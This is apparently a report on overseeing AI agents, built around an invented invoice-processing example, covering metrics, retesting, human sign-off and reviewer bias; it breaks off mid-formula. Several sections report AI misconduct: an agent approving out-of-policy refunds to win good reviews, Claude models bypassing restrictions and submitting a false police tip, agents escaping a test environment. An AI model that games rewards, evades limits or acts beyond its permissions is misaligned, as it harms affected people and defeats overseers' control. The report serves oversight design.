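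The steps an agent takes also affect its running cost. In TechRadar's *Why a platform-based approach matters for production readiness*, an executive at the software vendor EdgeVerve describes a customer service agent that answers correctly but queries the database repeatedly for a single question. Its answers pass every quality check, but the repeated queries make it increasingly expensive to run.

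Simple programs can check many steps without a language model. For each memo, the manufacturer's program confirms that the agent opened every document it cites, compared the bank details with the supplier's record and used only the systems on its allow-list. The firm should not require an exact sequence of steps, since an agent may have good reasons to look at the delivery record first. Experts then read the traces for a small sample of memos to look for problems that no fixed rule covers.

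All of this depends on a complete trace. Monte Carlo's *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026) reports a survey of 260 people at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, 165 of whom build agents. Only 47% of the builders said they could easily trace a failure from end to end. The others had to piece together several logs or do a lot of manual work. Monte Carlo sells monitoring software, so it has an interest in the finding, but the survey of IT and security decision-makers had a similar result.

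How much the steps matter depends on whether a person sees the work before it takes effect. Princeton's *Key Findings* on agent reliability suggests that moderate reliability may be enough where people review the output, but that 90% success with unpredictable failures is unacceptable for an agent acting alone. The invoice agent's emails to suppliers go out immediately, so the firm has reason to check the steps behind them more closely than those behind payments.

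### What overrides, complaints and reversals measure

Firms also collect figures that employees and suppliers produce in their ordinary work, so collecting them costs almost nothing. These figures help firms spot changes, but each depends on somebody noticing an error and acting on it.

The *override rate* is the share of memos that clerks reject or change. It measures disagreement with the agent, which is only loosely related to how often the agent is wrong. Suppose clerks correct 100 memos in March and 50 in June. The agent may have improved, or the clerks may have begun to approve its memos without reading them properly. The experts' sample can show which happened. If about 133 memos were wrong in each month, the agent has not improved, and clerks missed about 50 more errors in June than in March. Clerks also change memos for reasons other than errors, such as tone, so it helps if they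 record which of the rubric's criteria a memo failed.

*Correction time* is how long a clerk takes to fix a wrong memo, and it measures the labour that the agent's mistakes require. The average can rise even when the agent improves. If 80 easy corrections take two minutes each and 20 hard ones take 30 minutes each, the average is 7.6 minutes. If the agent then stops making half of the easy mistakes, the average rises to 11.3 minutes, although the clerks spend 80 fewer minutes on corrections in total. The manufacturer should therefore track the total as well. Neither figure includes errors the clerks missed, and a very quick correction may mean that a clerk fixed the amount without asking why it was wrong.

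People complain about errors that hurt them. A supplier who is underpaid will write within days, but one who is paid twice may say nothing. A fall in complaints could therefore mean that the agent has started to overpay. Even so, 52% of builders in Monte Carlo's survey said they discover problems through customer complaints, and 42% through manual work by engineers. An internal agent has fewer outsiders to complain about it, and employees used to its mistakes may fix them without telling anyone.

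A *reversal* is when a firm undoes something that has already taken effect, for example by recovering a duplicate payment or withdrawing the agent itself. It is better evidence of a real error than a clerk's edit, because somebody thought the matter serious enough to undo. But reversals come late, so the most recent months look better than they were. A duplicate payment made in March, for example, may not be found until the year-end audit.

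How often a firm withdraws its agents also depends on how closely it looks for failures. The communications company Sinch commissioned a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders, 74% of whom said they had shut down or rolled back a customer service agent because of governance failures. Among those who said their safeguards were fully mature, the share was 81%, according to ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service*. Sinch's head of product argues that the most advanced organisations see failures sooner. That is plausible, but they may also run more agents or give them riskier work. Either way, a low number of withdrawals doesn't necessarily mean that a firm's agents work well.

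A measure is especially misleading when the agent can influence it. Știrile ProTV reports that IBM found a customer service agent that had begun approving refunds outside company policy after such refunds earned good reviews. Anyone who followed only the reviews would have thought the agent was improving. The manufacturer would run the same risk if it judged its agent by supplier satisfaction, because the easiest way to satisfy a supplier is to pay in full without asking for proof of delivery.

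### How long an error can go unnoticed

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes actions that the company had not intended its Claude models to take, both in tests and in work for its own staff. Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact.

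The time between an agent's action and its discovery is known in one case. A Claude model submitted a false tip through a police department's website on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. The department publicly called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The department's systems had marked the tip as spam and nobody there had acted on it, so Anthropic received no complaint to alert it.

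Anthropic had already begun reviewing transcripts of its evaluations in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. The incidents were not discovered until late September, according to a White House statement quoted in Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Without the dates of the other actions, we cannot tell whether 72 days was typical.

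A check for broken instructions might have missed the false tip. Search Engine Journal reports that the model's instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information but did not forbid submitting forms. Any rules for checking an agent's steps will leave some things out, so people need to read a sample of traces without a checklist.

A delay of 72 days would be serious for the manufacturer, whose agent would handle about 24,000 invoices in that time. If the agent had begun to accept a type of forged delivery note in the first week, the firm might have paid for missing goods many times before anyone saw the pattern. Anthropic's main remedies were designed to stop actions in advance, which is quicker than finding them afterwards. The company cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations, moved some tests offline and restricted what its web tools can do. It also built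 software to detect and block similar actions automatically.

METR, an outside research organisation that evaluates AI models, questioned the methodology of Anthropic's report on the risks from its models but agreed that the risk was low, as the blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

The risk report deals with far more serious harms than a wrong payment, including harm from models that act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings. Even if a vendor is right that its model poses little risk of that kind, the manufacturer still needs its own traces and its own sample to learn how often its agent misreads a delivery note.

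### When to test again

Live sampling will eventually reveal that an agent has become worse, but with samples this small it can take months. The manufacturer therefore decides in advance which events require experts to test the agent again:

- The vendor updates or replaces the model.
- The firm changes the agent's instructions, its tools or the software around the model.
- A new group of suppliers, a new country or another department starts to use the agent.
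- The owner proposes to give it more authority.
- The firm changes its payment rules, in which case the answers in the reference set need checking too.
- Somebody changes the automated grader.
- The share of memos that the grader flags moves outside its usual range, in either direction.
- A serious error occurs that the existing tests would not have caught.
- Three months have passed since the last test.

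The range for flagged memos depends on the monthly volume. With 10,000 memos and an average of 600 flags, the count would fall between about 550 and 650 in 19 months out of 20 if only chance affected it. If the true error rate rose from 1.3% to 2.3%, the grader would flag about 675 memos, enough to trigger a test. Errors that the grader cannot detect would not change the count.

That is one reason to set a fixed date as well. Another is that something may change without the firm hearing about it. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* recommends re-evaluating agents at regular intervals, to detect declines in performance that might otherwise go unnoticed, and varying the conditions of each test. For example, renaming fields or reordering the data a tool returns shows whether an agent copes with small changes in its inputs.

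A retest can require less expert review than the original test. When the vendor releases a new model, the finance team runs the old and new versions of the agent on the same 300 recent invoices. If their recommendations differ on 24, experts judge only those 24, without knowing which version made which recommendation. They might find the new version right on 15 and the old one right on 9. That split could easily be chance, so the team has no good evidence that either version is better. But if one of the new version's nine errors on these invoices was a recommendation to pay into a fraudster's account, the team has grounds to hold back the update regardless of the totals.

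This comparison cannot reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the experts also grade a random sample of the invoices on which the two versions agreed. The developers should not have seen the invoices before.

The firm must also be able to return to the old version if the new one fails. This depends on whether the vendor still offers the old model and on the firm's own preparation. In Monte Carlo's survey, 36% said they could not disable or roll back a failing agent within minutes. The manufacturer can practise the switch in advance, on a day when clerks are free to process the invoices by hand.

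## What review and sign-off require of a person

The pump seals invoice can still go wrong after the agent has written its memo. The agent recommended paying £18,400 in full because the supplier produced a delivery note for the 40 missing seals. In this version of the story, the seals never arrived. Five people at the manufacturer deal with the invoice, and each does something different:

- An assistant in accounts *checks* it, which means comparing facts with a record or a rule. The sum is right, the purchase order exists and the file contains a delivery note for 40 seals.
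- A supervisor at the second site *reviews* it. The supervisor reads the papers looking for errors and notices that the signature on the delivery note belongs to someone who left in the spring. The supervisor has no power to stop a payment, so adds a comment to the file.
- A production manager *approves* it by replying "fine by me" to an email. Approval is agreement to a proposed action, and anyone can give it. This manager has read nothing and has no authority over payments.
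- A clerk with authority to release up to £25,000 gives *sign-off* without opening the file, and the money moves.
- The agent's owner has *oversight*, the wider power to monitor, interrupt, correct or withdraw the agent. The owner could stop it accepting delivery notes from the second site, but never hears about the invoice.

The firm overpays by £1,840, although one employee found the problem and another could have stopped the payment. A firm that claims to have "a human in the loop" could mean any of these five people.

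*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, recommends that teams review an agent's code and approve its actions separately. If an agent deleted a shared database while writing the code, a reviewer would not learn that from reading the finished code. Only 20% of the developers in the study logged or audited what their agents did.

### When a sign-off means something

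The clerk's sign-off followed the firm's rules but protected nobody. A sign-off is useful only if the reviewer sees the evidence, has time to examine it, knows the work, can refuse without penalty, and did not produce the item under review.

A clerk who sees the memo but not the delivery note cannot tell whether the note is genuine or forged, however carefully they read, because the memo would read the same either way. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on where autonomous systems need human judgement, gives the example of a bibliography entry, which looks equally complete whether or not the cited paper exists. Only a search of the literature can settle it. The paper also mentions a report by the consultancy Deloitte that the Australian government published with a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The error became known only after a university researcher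 alerted the media.

A clerk who has all the papers but only three minutes can spend 36 seconds on each of five documents and has no time to phone the second site. A temporary clerk with the whole afternoon might still not know who has left the company. In some fields, the knowledge needed to review work takes years to acquire. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out, for example, that verifying an agent's legal work requires a qualified practitioner.

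A clerk who has the papers, the time and the knowledge may still approve a payment that should be held if the manager complains about every late one. Dan Leiva, who runs an advisory firm, argues in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that nobody will stop a process if they are penalized for it.

The software also has to enforce a refusal. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a proposed design for controlling company agents, allows three outcomes when an agent asks for approval. Approval lets the action continue, refusal ends it, and if nobody answers in time the action ends or waits. If silence counted as approval, payments could go through while the clerk responsible for them was on holiday. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, raises the further problem that an agent may find another way to do what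 someone has just denied. The invoice agent might respond to a refusal by drafting two payments of £9,200 and sending them to a clerk with a £10,000 limit. The manufacturer can prevent this by applying the limit to the purchase order rather than to each payment.

### Maker-checker rules and code review

Finance departments have long required one person to enter a payment and another to release it, an arrangement known as *maker-checker*. It guards against fraud, and also against honest mistakes, which people tend to miss in their own work because they read what they meant to write. When an agent drafts the payment, it is the maker and should not be able to release the money.

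The same restriction should apply to the employee who set the agent to work. If a buyer orders the seals, asks the agent to prepare the invoice and then signs it off, the same person has both ordered and approved. But the buyer probably knows the order better than anyone in accounts, so an independent signer may know less about it. The manufacturer can have both independence and knowledge if the buyer or the site supervisor reviews the papers and a clerk signs, provided that the system accepts the sign-off only after the clerk has read and answered the reviewer's comments.

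Software companies apply a similar rule when a second developer reviews a change before it is merged into the main code. GitLab (2026), which sells a software development platform, describes approval policies that determine who must sign off on a change, whether an agent or a developer opened it. In GitLab's *AI-Assisted Development Playbook*, a person reviews the change after automated tests and before it is merged. The playbook tells teams to reach Level 2 of its 0-to-3 maturity scale, which requires designated code owners and a checklist for reviewers, before they let agents do more than suggest completions. A rule separating author from reviewer appears only at Level 3, so a team could meet the condition for giving agents more work without it.

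The methods of code review only partly apply to invoices handled by an agent. A code reviewer can see every line that changed and run the tests again, while a clerk approving an invoice starts from the agent's own summary. A wrong payment is also harder to undo than a bad code change, because the firm has to ask for its money back, whereas a team can usually restore the old version of a program.

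### Where a final sign-off belongs

Li and colleagues argue that firms should decide what a judgement needs before they decide who makes it. They use the term *anchor* for any point where outside information or a human-authorised standard enters an autonomous system. The designer first asks what information the judgement needs and whether the system's own record contains it. The next questions are who should check and how often, and then who may change the goal and who signs off.

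They grade each task on how easily someone can verify the output, how long and irreversible the chain of actions is, how far people dispute the goal, and how much formal accountability the decision carries. The grades lead to five tiers:

| Tier | Examples | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mechanically verifiable | Compiling code, reconciling settlements | Write the specification and review the verifier in advance |
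| 2. Statistically auditable | Classification, first screening for risk | Audit samples and monitor continuously |
| 3. Long and open-ended | Automated operations | Check at intervals and before irreversible actions, and handle exceptions |
| 4. Goal-setting | Research agendas, product definition | Set and revise the goals, with AI as adviser |
| 5. Needing an answerable person | Medical sign-off, court decisions, release of safety-critical engineering | Give final sign-off |

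One job can fall into several tiers. The invoice agent's arithmetic belongs in Tier 1, its sorting of invoices by risk in Tier 2, and its exchanges with suppliers in Tier 3. The firm's payment rules belong in Tier 4.

Final human sign-off appears only in Tier 5, and only where "governing rules require an answerable person". Li and colleagues add that the signer needs adequate evidence, time and powers, and that without these, people take the blame for outcomes they could not control.

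For Tier 3, the paper offers a formula for how far apart the checks may be. If each step is correct with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier steps were, then *L* steps in a row are all correct with probability at least *p*^*L*. To keep that figure at or above a target *t*, the longest permissible run is:

*L* = ln *t* ÷ ln *p*, rounded down

If each of the invoice agent's steps is 99% reliable and the firm wants a 90% chance that a whole run is correct, it can allow ten steps between checks. At 98% it can allow only five. The interval between checks therefore depends heavily on the reliability of each step, which the firm has to measure for itself, as the paper acknowledges.

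The benefit of the checks depends heavily on the person doing them. In an illustration by Li and colleagues, a 100-step task has eight checkpoints, each correcting 99% of the errors that reach it. The chance that at least one checkpoint leaves an error uncorrected is then at most 3.8%. If each corrected only 80%, the same formula would put the limit at 56%. The paper leaves open whether intermediate checks are worthwhile.

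A more basic objection is that the grades are high, medium or low, so two managers could put the same payment in different tiers. Another is that the rule for Tier 5 takes existing requirements as given. Under it, a hospital must obtain the signature that its regulator demands, but the manufacturer can't use the rule to decide whether to require one for a £150 invoice. The claim in the title is also narrower than it sounds. In the paper, a sensor or a database can supply missing information, and a validated program can do the checking. People remain essential because the paper covers only systems that serve human purposes and defines the authority over those purposes as a person or an institution. That is a reasonable position on who should set goals, but it isn't evidence that a clerk must read every invoice.

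### Sorting actions by risk

Firms decide which actions need sign-off mostly by considering how much damage a mistake would do and whether they could undo it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-stage gate. Software first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. If the categories are too coarse, the gate blocks safe actions, and if they are too fine, they become a burden to maintain.

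According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent should stop and ask if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. Any one of these is enough, so an agent that is 99% confident still has to ask before making an irreversible payment.

A limit on each action does not limit the total across many actions. If 3,000 of the manufacturer's monthly invoices are for less than £200 and average £90, an agent free to pay them would pay out £270,000 a month. A fraudster who learned of the limit could send 40 invoices for £190 and collect £7,600 without exceeding it. The firm therefore also needs a cap on the total paid to each supplier. With a cap of £1,000 a month, the agent would pay five of those invoices and send the sixth to a clerk.

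The manufacturer's rules might look like this:

| Action | Can the firm undo a mistake? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a delivery record | Nothing to undo | Agent acts alone |
| Draft a payment | Yes, before sign-off | Agent acts alone |
| Email a supplier | No, but it can send a correction | Agent acts alone up to a daily limit, while an employee watches |
| Release a payment | Only if the recipient or the bank returns the money | A clerk signs off |
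| Change a supplier's bank details | Rarely, once money has gone to a fraudster | Agent may not; an employee phones the supplier |

ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* also uses an invoice agent as its example and suggests verifying new bank details through a process the agent doesn't control.

Some of the agent's questions are requests for information rather than permission. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, distinguishes the two. The invoice agent needs someone with authority to approve a payment, but anyone who knows the order can tell it which of two purchase orders applies. If both kinds of question go into the same queue, the clerk with authority spends time on questions a colleague could answer.

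Firms should write these rules down for everyone. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that the freedom developers gave their agents varied much more between developers than between activities. If clerks at the manufacturer varied in the same way, an invoice's treatment would depend on which clerk received it.

### What Cognizant and Amazon do

Cognizant, an IT services company, uses agents in its internal processes. Its chief AI officer, Babak Hodjat, told TechTarget that people must sign off on transactions that an agent initiates, based on criteria such as legal review, regulation or ethics, and that Cognizant builds this requirement into the agents' design. As the company comes to trust the agents more, it is letting them make more decisions on their own. Agents can still flag a transaction for a person, for example because it is out of scope, and often one agent does this for another's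 work. The reviewing agent then determines which transactions people see, so Cognizant would need to test how often it misses one it should have flagged. Hodjat gave no figures on this.

Amazon's reported sign-off rule is not good evidence of what large firms do, because the company denies it. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that, after several failures of its shopping site, Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relays the report along with Amazon's denial. Amazon also published a reply saying it was false that engineers using AI tools faced new approval requirements. According to the company, only one incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code.

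Reports based on internal documents describe a different measure, which is consistent with Amazon's denial. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes extra approvals, fuller documentation and automated checks for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. By this account, Amazon added approvals where a bad change could do the most damage, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote it.

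The one incident that did involve an AI tool also shows the limits of sign-off. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A senior colleague would have caught the error only if they knew the wiki was out of date. Amazon attributes the damage to its own systems, which let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. Limiting what any single change can affect contains the damage even when every reviewer misses the mistake.

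### How much people can review

Reading all 10,000 memos at three minutes each takes 500 hours a month. Reading only the 600 that the automated grader flags, at ten minutes each, takes 100 hours. The difference is the work of more than two and a half full-time clerks.

The firm may lose little accuracy overall. In the earlier example, about 133 memos a month were wrong, and in March clerks who read everything corrected 100 of them. The grader flags about 107 of the 133, so clerks who read only flagged memos would need to correct about 93% of those to match the March result. The extra seven minutes may make that possible, but the firm has to test it, because reviewers often miss errors even when they are looking for them.

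The greater risk is the 27 or so wrong memos that nobody reads. The grader misses these errors, and a fraudster who discovers one can exploit it every week. Clerks may also come to assume that a flag means nothing, because more than four in five flagged memos are correct.

The manufacturer can use some of the time saved to reduce these risks. Reading 200 randomly chosen unflagged memos adds 33 hours, and reading every invoice above £20,000, say 300, adds 50. The total is about 183 hours, well under half of the original 500.

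Somebody also has to sign for the thousands of memos that no one has read, because the payment system requires a recorded approval. GitLab's *Guiding Principles* for internal AI allow an employee, as confidence grows, to review a sample and then approve 100 actions at once. The person who signs a batch can vouch for the sampling and the limits, but not for any particular invoice. The record should show which memos somebody read, or an auditor will assume that a clerk examined all of them.

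### The case for fewer approvals

Approvals cause delay. If the pump seal supplier offered 2% off for payment within ten days, an invoice that waited two weeks for approval would cost the manufacturer £368. GitLab's *Non-Linear Productivity* (September 2026) argues that agents have made code easy to produce, and that the bottleneck is now the steps that follow, including human review. The company is working towards releasing changes without a person involved.

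Too many requests also make each approval less meaningful. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving, rather than growing trust. But the approval rate alone is too simple a test for this. One executive quoted by ITPro suggests that a firm probably has a rubber stamp if people approve 99% of what an AI proposes, but if 1.3% of the invoice agent's memos are wrong, a clerk who catches every error and raises no false alarms will approve 98.7% of them.

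These are strong reasons to drop approvals for small, reversible actions, where people add delay and catch little, but much weaker reasons where the firm cannot undo the action. GitLab makes removing people conditional on an architecture that can deliver a change to a defined group of customers without affecting any others, and accepts that its engineers may spend more time on review in the near term. Payments have no equivalent of a small trial release that the firm can take back. GitLab's five measures for the project cover only waiting times, the number of revisions and the size of changes. Because none counts faults that reach customers, all five could improve while the software got worse.

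### Widening an agent's authority and taking it back

GitLab's *Guiding Principles* sets out three stages, called crawl, walk and run. In the first, the agent makes suggestions and people make every decision. In the second, it prepares routine tasks and waits for approval. In the third, it acts alone within set limits and people handle exceptions, but an agent should reach this stage only where it has proved reliable and errors are low-risk or reversible. Teams should state in advance what success rate justifies each move to the next stage, and be able to return to an earlier one if problems emerge. GitLab's *Working with agents* adds that an agent's autonomy should widen only as far as people can verify its work.

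GitLab's proposed measures for the middle stage include the share of outputs that people approve without changes. That share has the same weakness as the override rate, so the manufacturer should rely on its experts' blind sample instead.

The owner needs more evidence when more is at stake. Before letting the agent pay invoices under £200, the team has experts judge 300 of them, which takes 50 hours at ten minutes each. If they find no serious errors, the true rate is probably below 1%, or fewer than 30 errors a month among 3,000 invoices. At an average of £90 each, those errors would cost at most about £2,700 a month, and the firm would save 150 hours of clerks' time. The owner might reasonably accept that risk for small bills from established suppliers, with the monthly cap in place. The same test would not justify letting the agent pay £18,400 invoices on its own.

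The owner's written decision should cover which invoices qualify, when the permission expires and what suspends it sooner, such as a serious error or a new version of the model. Any clerk should be able to suspend the permission at once, but only the owner should be able to restore it, after a new test. While the permission is suspended, 3,000 small invoices a month go back to the clerks. At three minutes each, they take 150 hours, about one full-time job. If the firm has already cut that job, its managers will be under pressure to leave the agent running.

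## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

At the invented manufacturer, the clerks who read all 10,000 memos in March corrected 100 of the 133 or so that were wrong, a catch rate of 75%. Real reviewers may do much worse. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave finance managers five budgets and human resources managers five job descriptions, all with errors built in. The managers had 20 minutes to flag the errors, or four minutes a document, compared with three minutes an invoice for the manufacturer's clerks. Those who believed that an AI tool had written the drafts found 41% of the errors on average, and about three in ten of the items they flagged were not errors.

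These managers all had at least two years' professional experience and handled documents of this kind at least once a quarter. But the budgets belonged to an imaginary company and no real money depended on them, so clerks who know their own suppliers may catch more errors. At a 41% catch rate, the clerks would have caught about 55 of the 133 wrong memos.

### Calling the agent an employee

Wiles and her co-authors designed the experiment to test whether people check work differently when their firm treats an AI agent as a colleague. Some firms give an agent a name, a job title and a place on the organisation chart. The paper's example is an accounts agent called Heath Ledger, which does almost the same work as the manufacturer's agent but has a job description and monthly performance reviews.

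The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers. Of these, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their employer lists AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. The practice was more common at very large companies.

About a week later, 857 of the managers came back for the experiment. The researchers randomly gave each of them one of three accounts of who had drafted the documents:

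- an AI tool that the manager had recently started using
- "ALEX-3", an AI employee who had reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the department's organisation chart
- "Alex", a human employee in the same position

The documents and their errors were identical. The researchers dropped 44 people who failed an attention check, which left 813. Another 100 submitted no reviewed documents, so the accuracy results cover 713.

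The main measure of accuracy combines *recall*, the share of errors that a manager found, with *precision*, the share of the manager's flags that were right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both missed errors and false alarms lower it. Across all the managers, the AI-employee label made no significant difference to F1 or to any other main outcome, compared with the AI-tool label. The differences appeared only among managers whose organisations already had agents on their charts:

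| Managers with AI agents on their firm's chart | Told "AI tool" | Change when told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | 0.44 | down 0.07, or 16% |
| Share of errors found (recall) | 37% | down 7 points, or 19% |
| Asked for another reviewer | 50% | up 22 points, or 44% |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | down 9 points |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | 19% | up 8 points |

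Managers in the same group did no worse when they thought a human employee had written the drafts, so the word "employee" alone doesn't explain this. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles's explanation is that people regard a mistake in a spreadsheet as their own, but might blame the spreadsheet if everybody called it Steve. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass describes a similar case in which staff at a real organisation respond to errors by asking why Kevin, an AI agent, made a mistake.

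The rise in requests for another reviewer is harder to interpret than the fall in accuracy. When an extra review was free, nearly everyone asked for one. The researchers therefore used a version in which managers who asked gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Managers who found only 30% of the errors were usually right to ask. Among managers with agents on their charts, the AI-employee label raised the share of correct decisions about whether to ask by about 17 percentage points.

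A second review makes up for the lost care only if the second reviewer catches enough of the errors the first one misses. If the label cuts the share of errors one manager catches from 37% to 30%, a second manager who independently catches 30% brings the combined share to 51%, for twice the labour. In practice, the second manager will tend to miss the same difficult errors as the first, and may also be less careful because someone has already checked.

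### How much weight the subgroup result can bear

If 23% of the final sample had agents on their charts, as in the survey, about 60 managers in that group saw each label. The label's effect on accuracy differed by 0.084 between this group and everyone else, with a standard error of 0.039. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. The evidence is stronger for extra reviews, where that probability is well under 1%, and weaker for the shifts in responsibility, where it is between 5% and 10%.

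Wiles and colleagues ran this comparison on 24 outcomes, so about one should have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance. Four did, but two of those, F1 and recall, largely measure the same thing. Bedard's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), the trial's public registration, lists the outcomes in advance but keeps the analysis plan private, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers planned the comparison before they saw the data. The registration also shows that the researchers did not balance the three labels within the group that had agents on their charts. With some 60 people per label, the better reviewers could have ended up under one label by chance.

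The researchers checked whether the chart was a proxy for another factor. Splitting the managers by daily use of AI, by technology industry or by company size did not reproduce the fall in accuracy. The split by size did show that the AI-employee label moved about six points of responsibility from the manager to the AI at companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, but hardly any at larger companies.

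Three of the four authors work for a research institute of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on adopting AI. BCG has a commercial interest in the finding that the way a firm introduces its agents affects the quality of work. However, the lead author is at Boston University, the paper reports the null result for the full sample in its main findings, and its tables are detailed enough to show how fragile some of the estimates are.

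BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary of a *Harvard Business Review* article, says that more than 1,200 managers in a study identified 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee. It omits that the effect appeared only where agents were already on the organization chart, as does Fortune (2026). The 18% figure is probably for recall, which fell in the paper by 0.071 from a base of 0.37, or about 19%. The 16% figure is for F1. BCG's summary gives no calculation that would explain the small difference between 18% and 19%.

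The detailed figures here come from a draft dated 13 March 2026. The draft dates the experiment to January 2025, which must be a misprint because the registration lists 9 to 16 January 2026. According to HCAMag, a July version has a slightly different title and still reports 16%.

A firm deciding whether to name its agent Kevin loses little by calling it a tool instead, so even tentative evidence is reason enough to do so. But the reviewers' low recall is a bigger problem than the label. At 37% recall, the manufacturer's clerks would have missed more than 80 of 133 wrong memos, and a fall to 30% would mean missing about nine more.

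### Habit, fatigue and lost awareness

The experiment lasted 20 minutes, but a clerk reviews memos all year. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, collect research on people who supervise automated systems for longer periods, and argue that supervising these systems weakens the abilities needed to do it.

Part of the problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there are signs that it is wrong. Anchoring also makes people more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. The invoice agent's memo makes both effects more likely, because the clerk reads "pay £18,400 in full" before checking the papers. According to Mitchell and her co-authors, studies have also found that people take fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. A memo that fluently describes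 and cites a forged delivery note may therefore seem accurate.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from missing errors. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu studied experienced developers who supervise coding agents. Mitchell and colleagues, who include Passi, report that these developers took shortcuts to save time, such as treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. A clerk who assumes that the agent has read every document listed in its memo is taking the same kind of shortcut.

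*Approval fatigue* sets in when an agent asks for permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they are approving. The idea is plausible and many users describe it, but Mitchell and her co-authors cite thin evidence for it. Their four sources are a company's blog post, an online encyclopedia by an anonymous author, a working paper on ways to trap AI agents, and a 2013 study of boredom in people supervising several unmanned vehicles.

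*Situation awareness* means noticing and understanding what is going on in a system. Endsley and Kiris described in 1995 how people lose it when they move from doing a task to watching a machine do it. At the manufacturer, an employee watches the agent's emails to suppliers go out. Somebody who used to write those emails would know that one supplier always sends its delivery notes late. An employee who has only watched them for a year may not see anything odd when a note from that supplier arrives within minutes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already called this an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is for its failure. Agents add to the difficulty because they produce plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. Separately, people's skills may also fade over years.

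Poor review can also affect the agent. If the firm or its vendor uses clerks' approvals to train the agent, tired clerks will reward memos that are easy to skim and sound confident. The next version will then produce more of them, even for invoices where a memo that expressed doubt would have been more accurate. Mitchell and her co-authors present this as a risk but don't show that it has happened. The manufacturer can avoid it by training on its experts' blind judgements instead of clerks' approvals.

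*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no new measurements. It draws heavily on studies of earlier automation and on users' self-reports. It makes a good case that these failures occur, but it does not estimate how many errors an accounts clerk would miss because of them.

### Will people adapt?

Mitchell and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that people will learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines and autocomplete. If people did learn, firms that redesign their work around today's findings would be solving a temporary problem. First, a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions, often as part of a long plan already under way. Second, users report difficulty staying attentive, and an early study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Third,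 agents are changing too quickly for people's habits to catch up.

None of these settles the matter. Reports from a technology's first years would look the same whether or not people later adapt, and brain activity during essay writing is weak evidence of how people check invoices. The point about authorising actions is stronger, because practice may not fix that problem. People adapt when they find out that they were wrong. Someone who follows a bad search result usually notices, but a clerk who approves a forged delivery note may not find out until an auditor discovers it a year later, if anyone does.

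In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers who used AI every day reviewed the documents about as accurately as those who used it less. This is limited evidence that familiarity with AI neither improved nor noticeably worsened their ability to check its work. The comparison is only a correlation, and daily users may have differed from the others in many other ways.

### Why a more accurate agent gets less scrutiny

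Reviewers may also reasonably stop checking a good agent, because the effort is nearly always wasted. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the result the "human-AI contracting paradox". Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the pay needed to keep people alert rises sharply as the AI's errors become rarer. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows that the problem extends to a much wider range of payment schemes.

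Suppose a reviewer receives a payment *R* for each memo that is correct after review. The agent gets a memo wrong with probability *p*. The reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, and corrects a wrong memo with probability *e*. Effort costs the reviewer *e*²/2, so a quick look costs little and each equal increase in effort costs more than the last.

The final memo is wrong only if the agent errs and the reviewer misses it, which has probability *p*(1 − *e*). The reviewer's expected gain from a memo is therefore:

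*R* × (1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e*²/2

A little more effort raises the expected payment at a rate of *Rp* and the cost at a rate of *e*. The reviewer does best where the two are equal:

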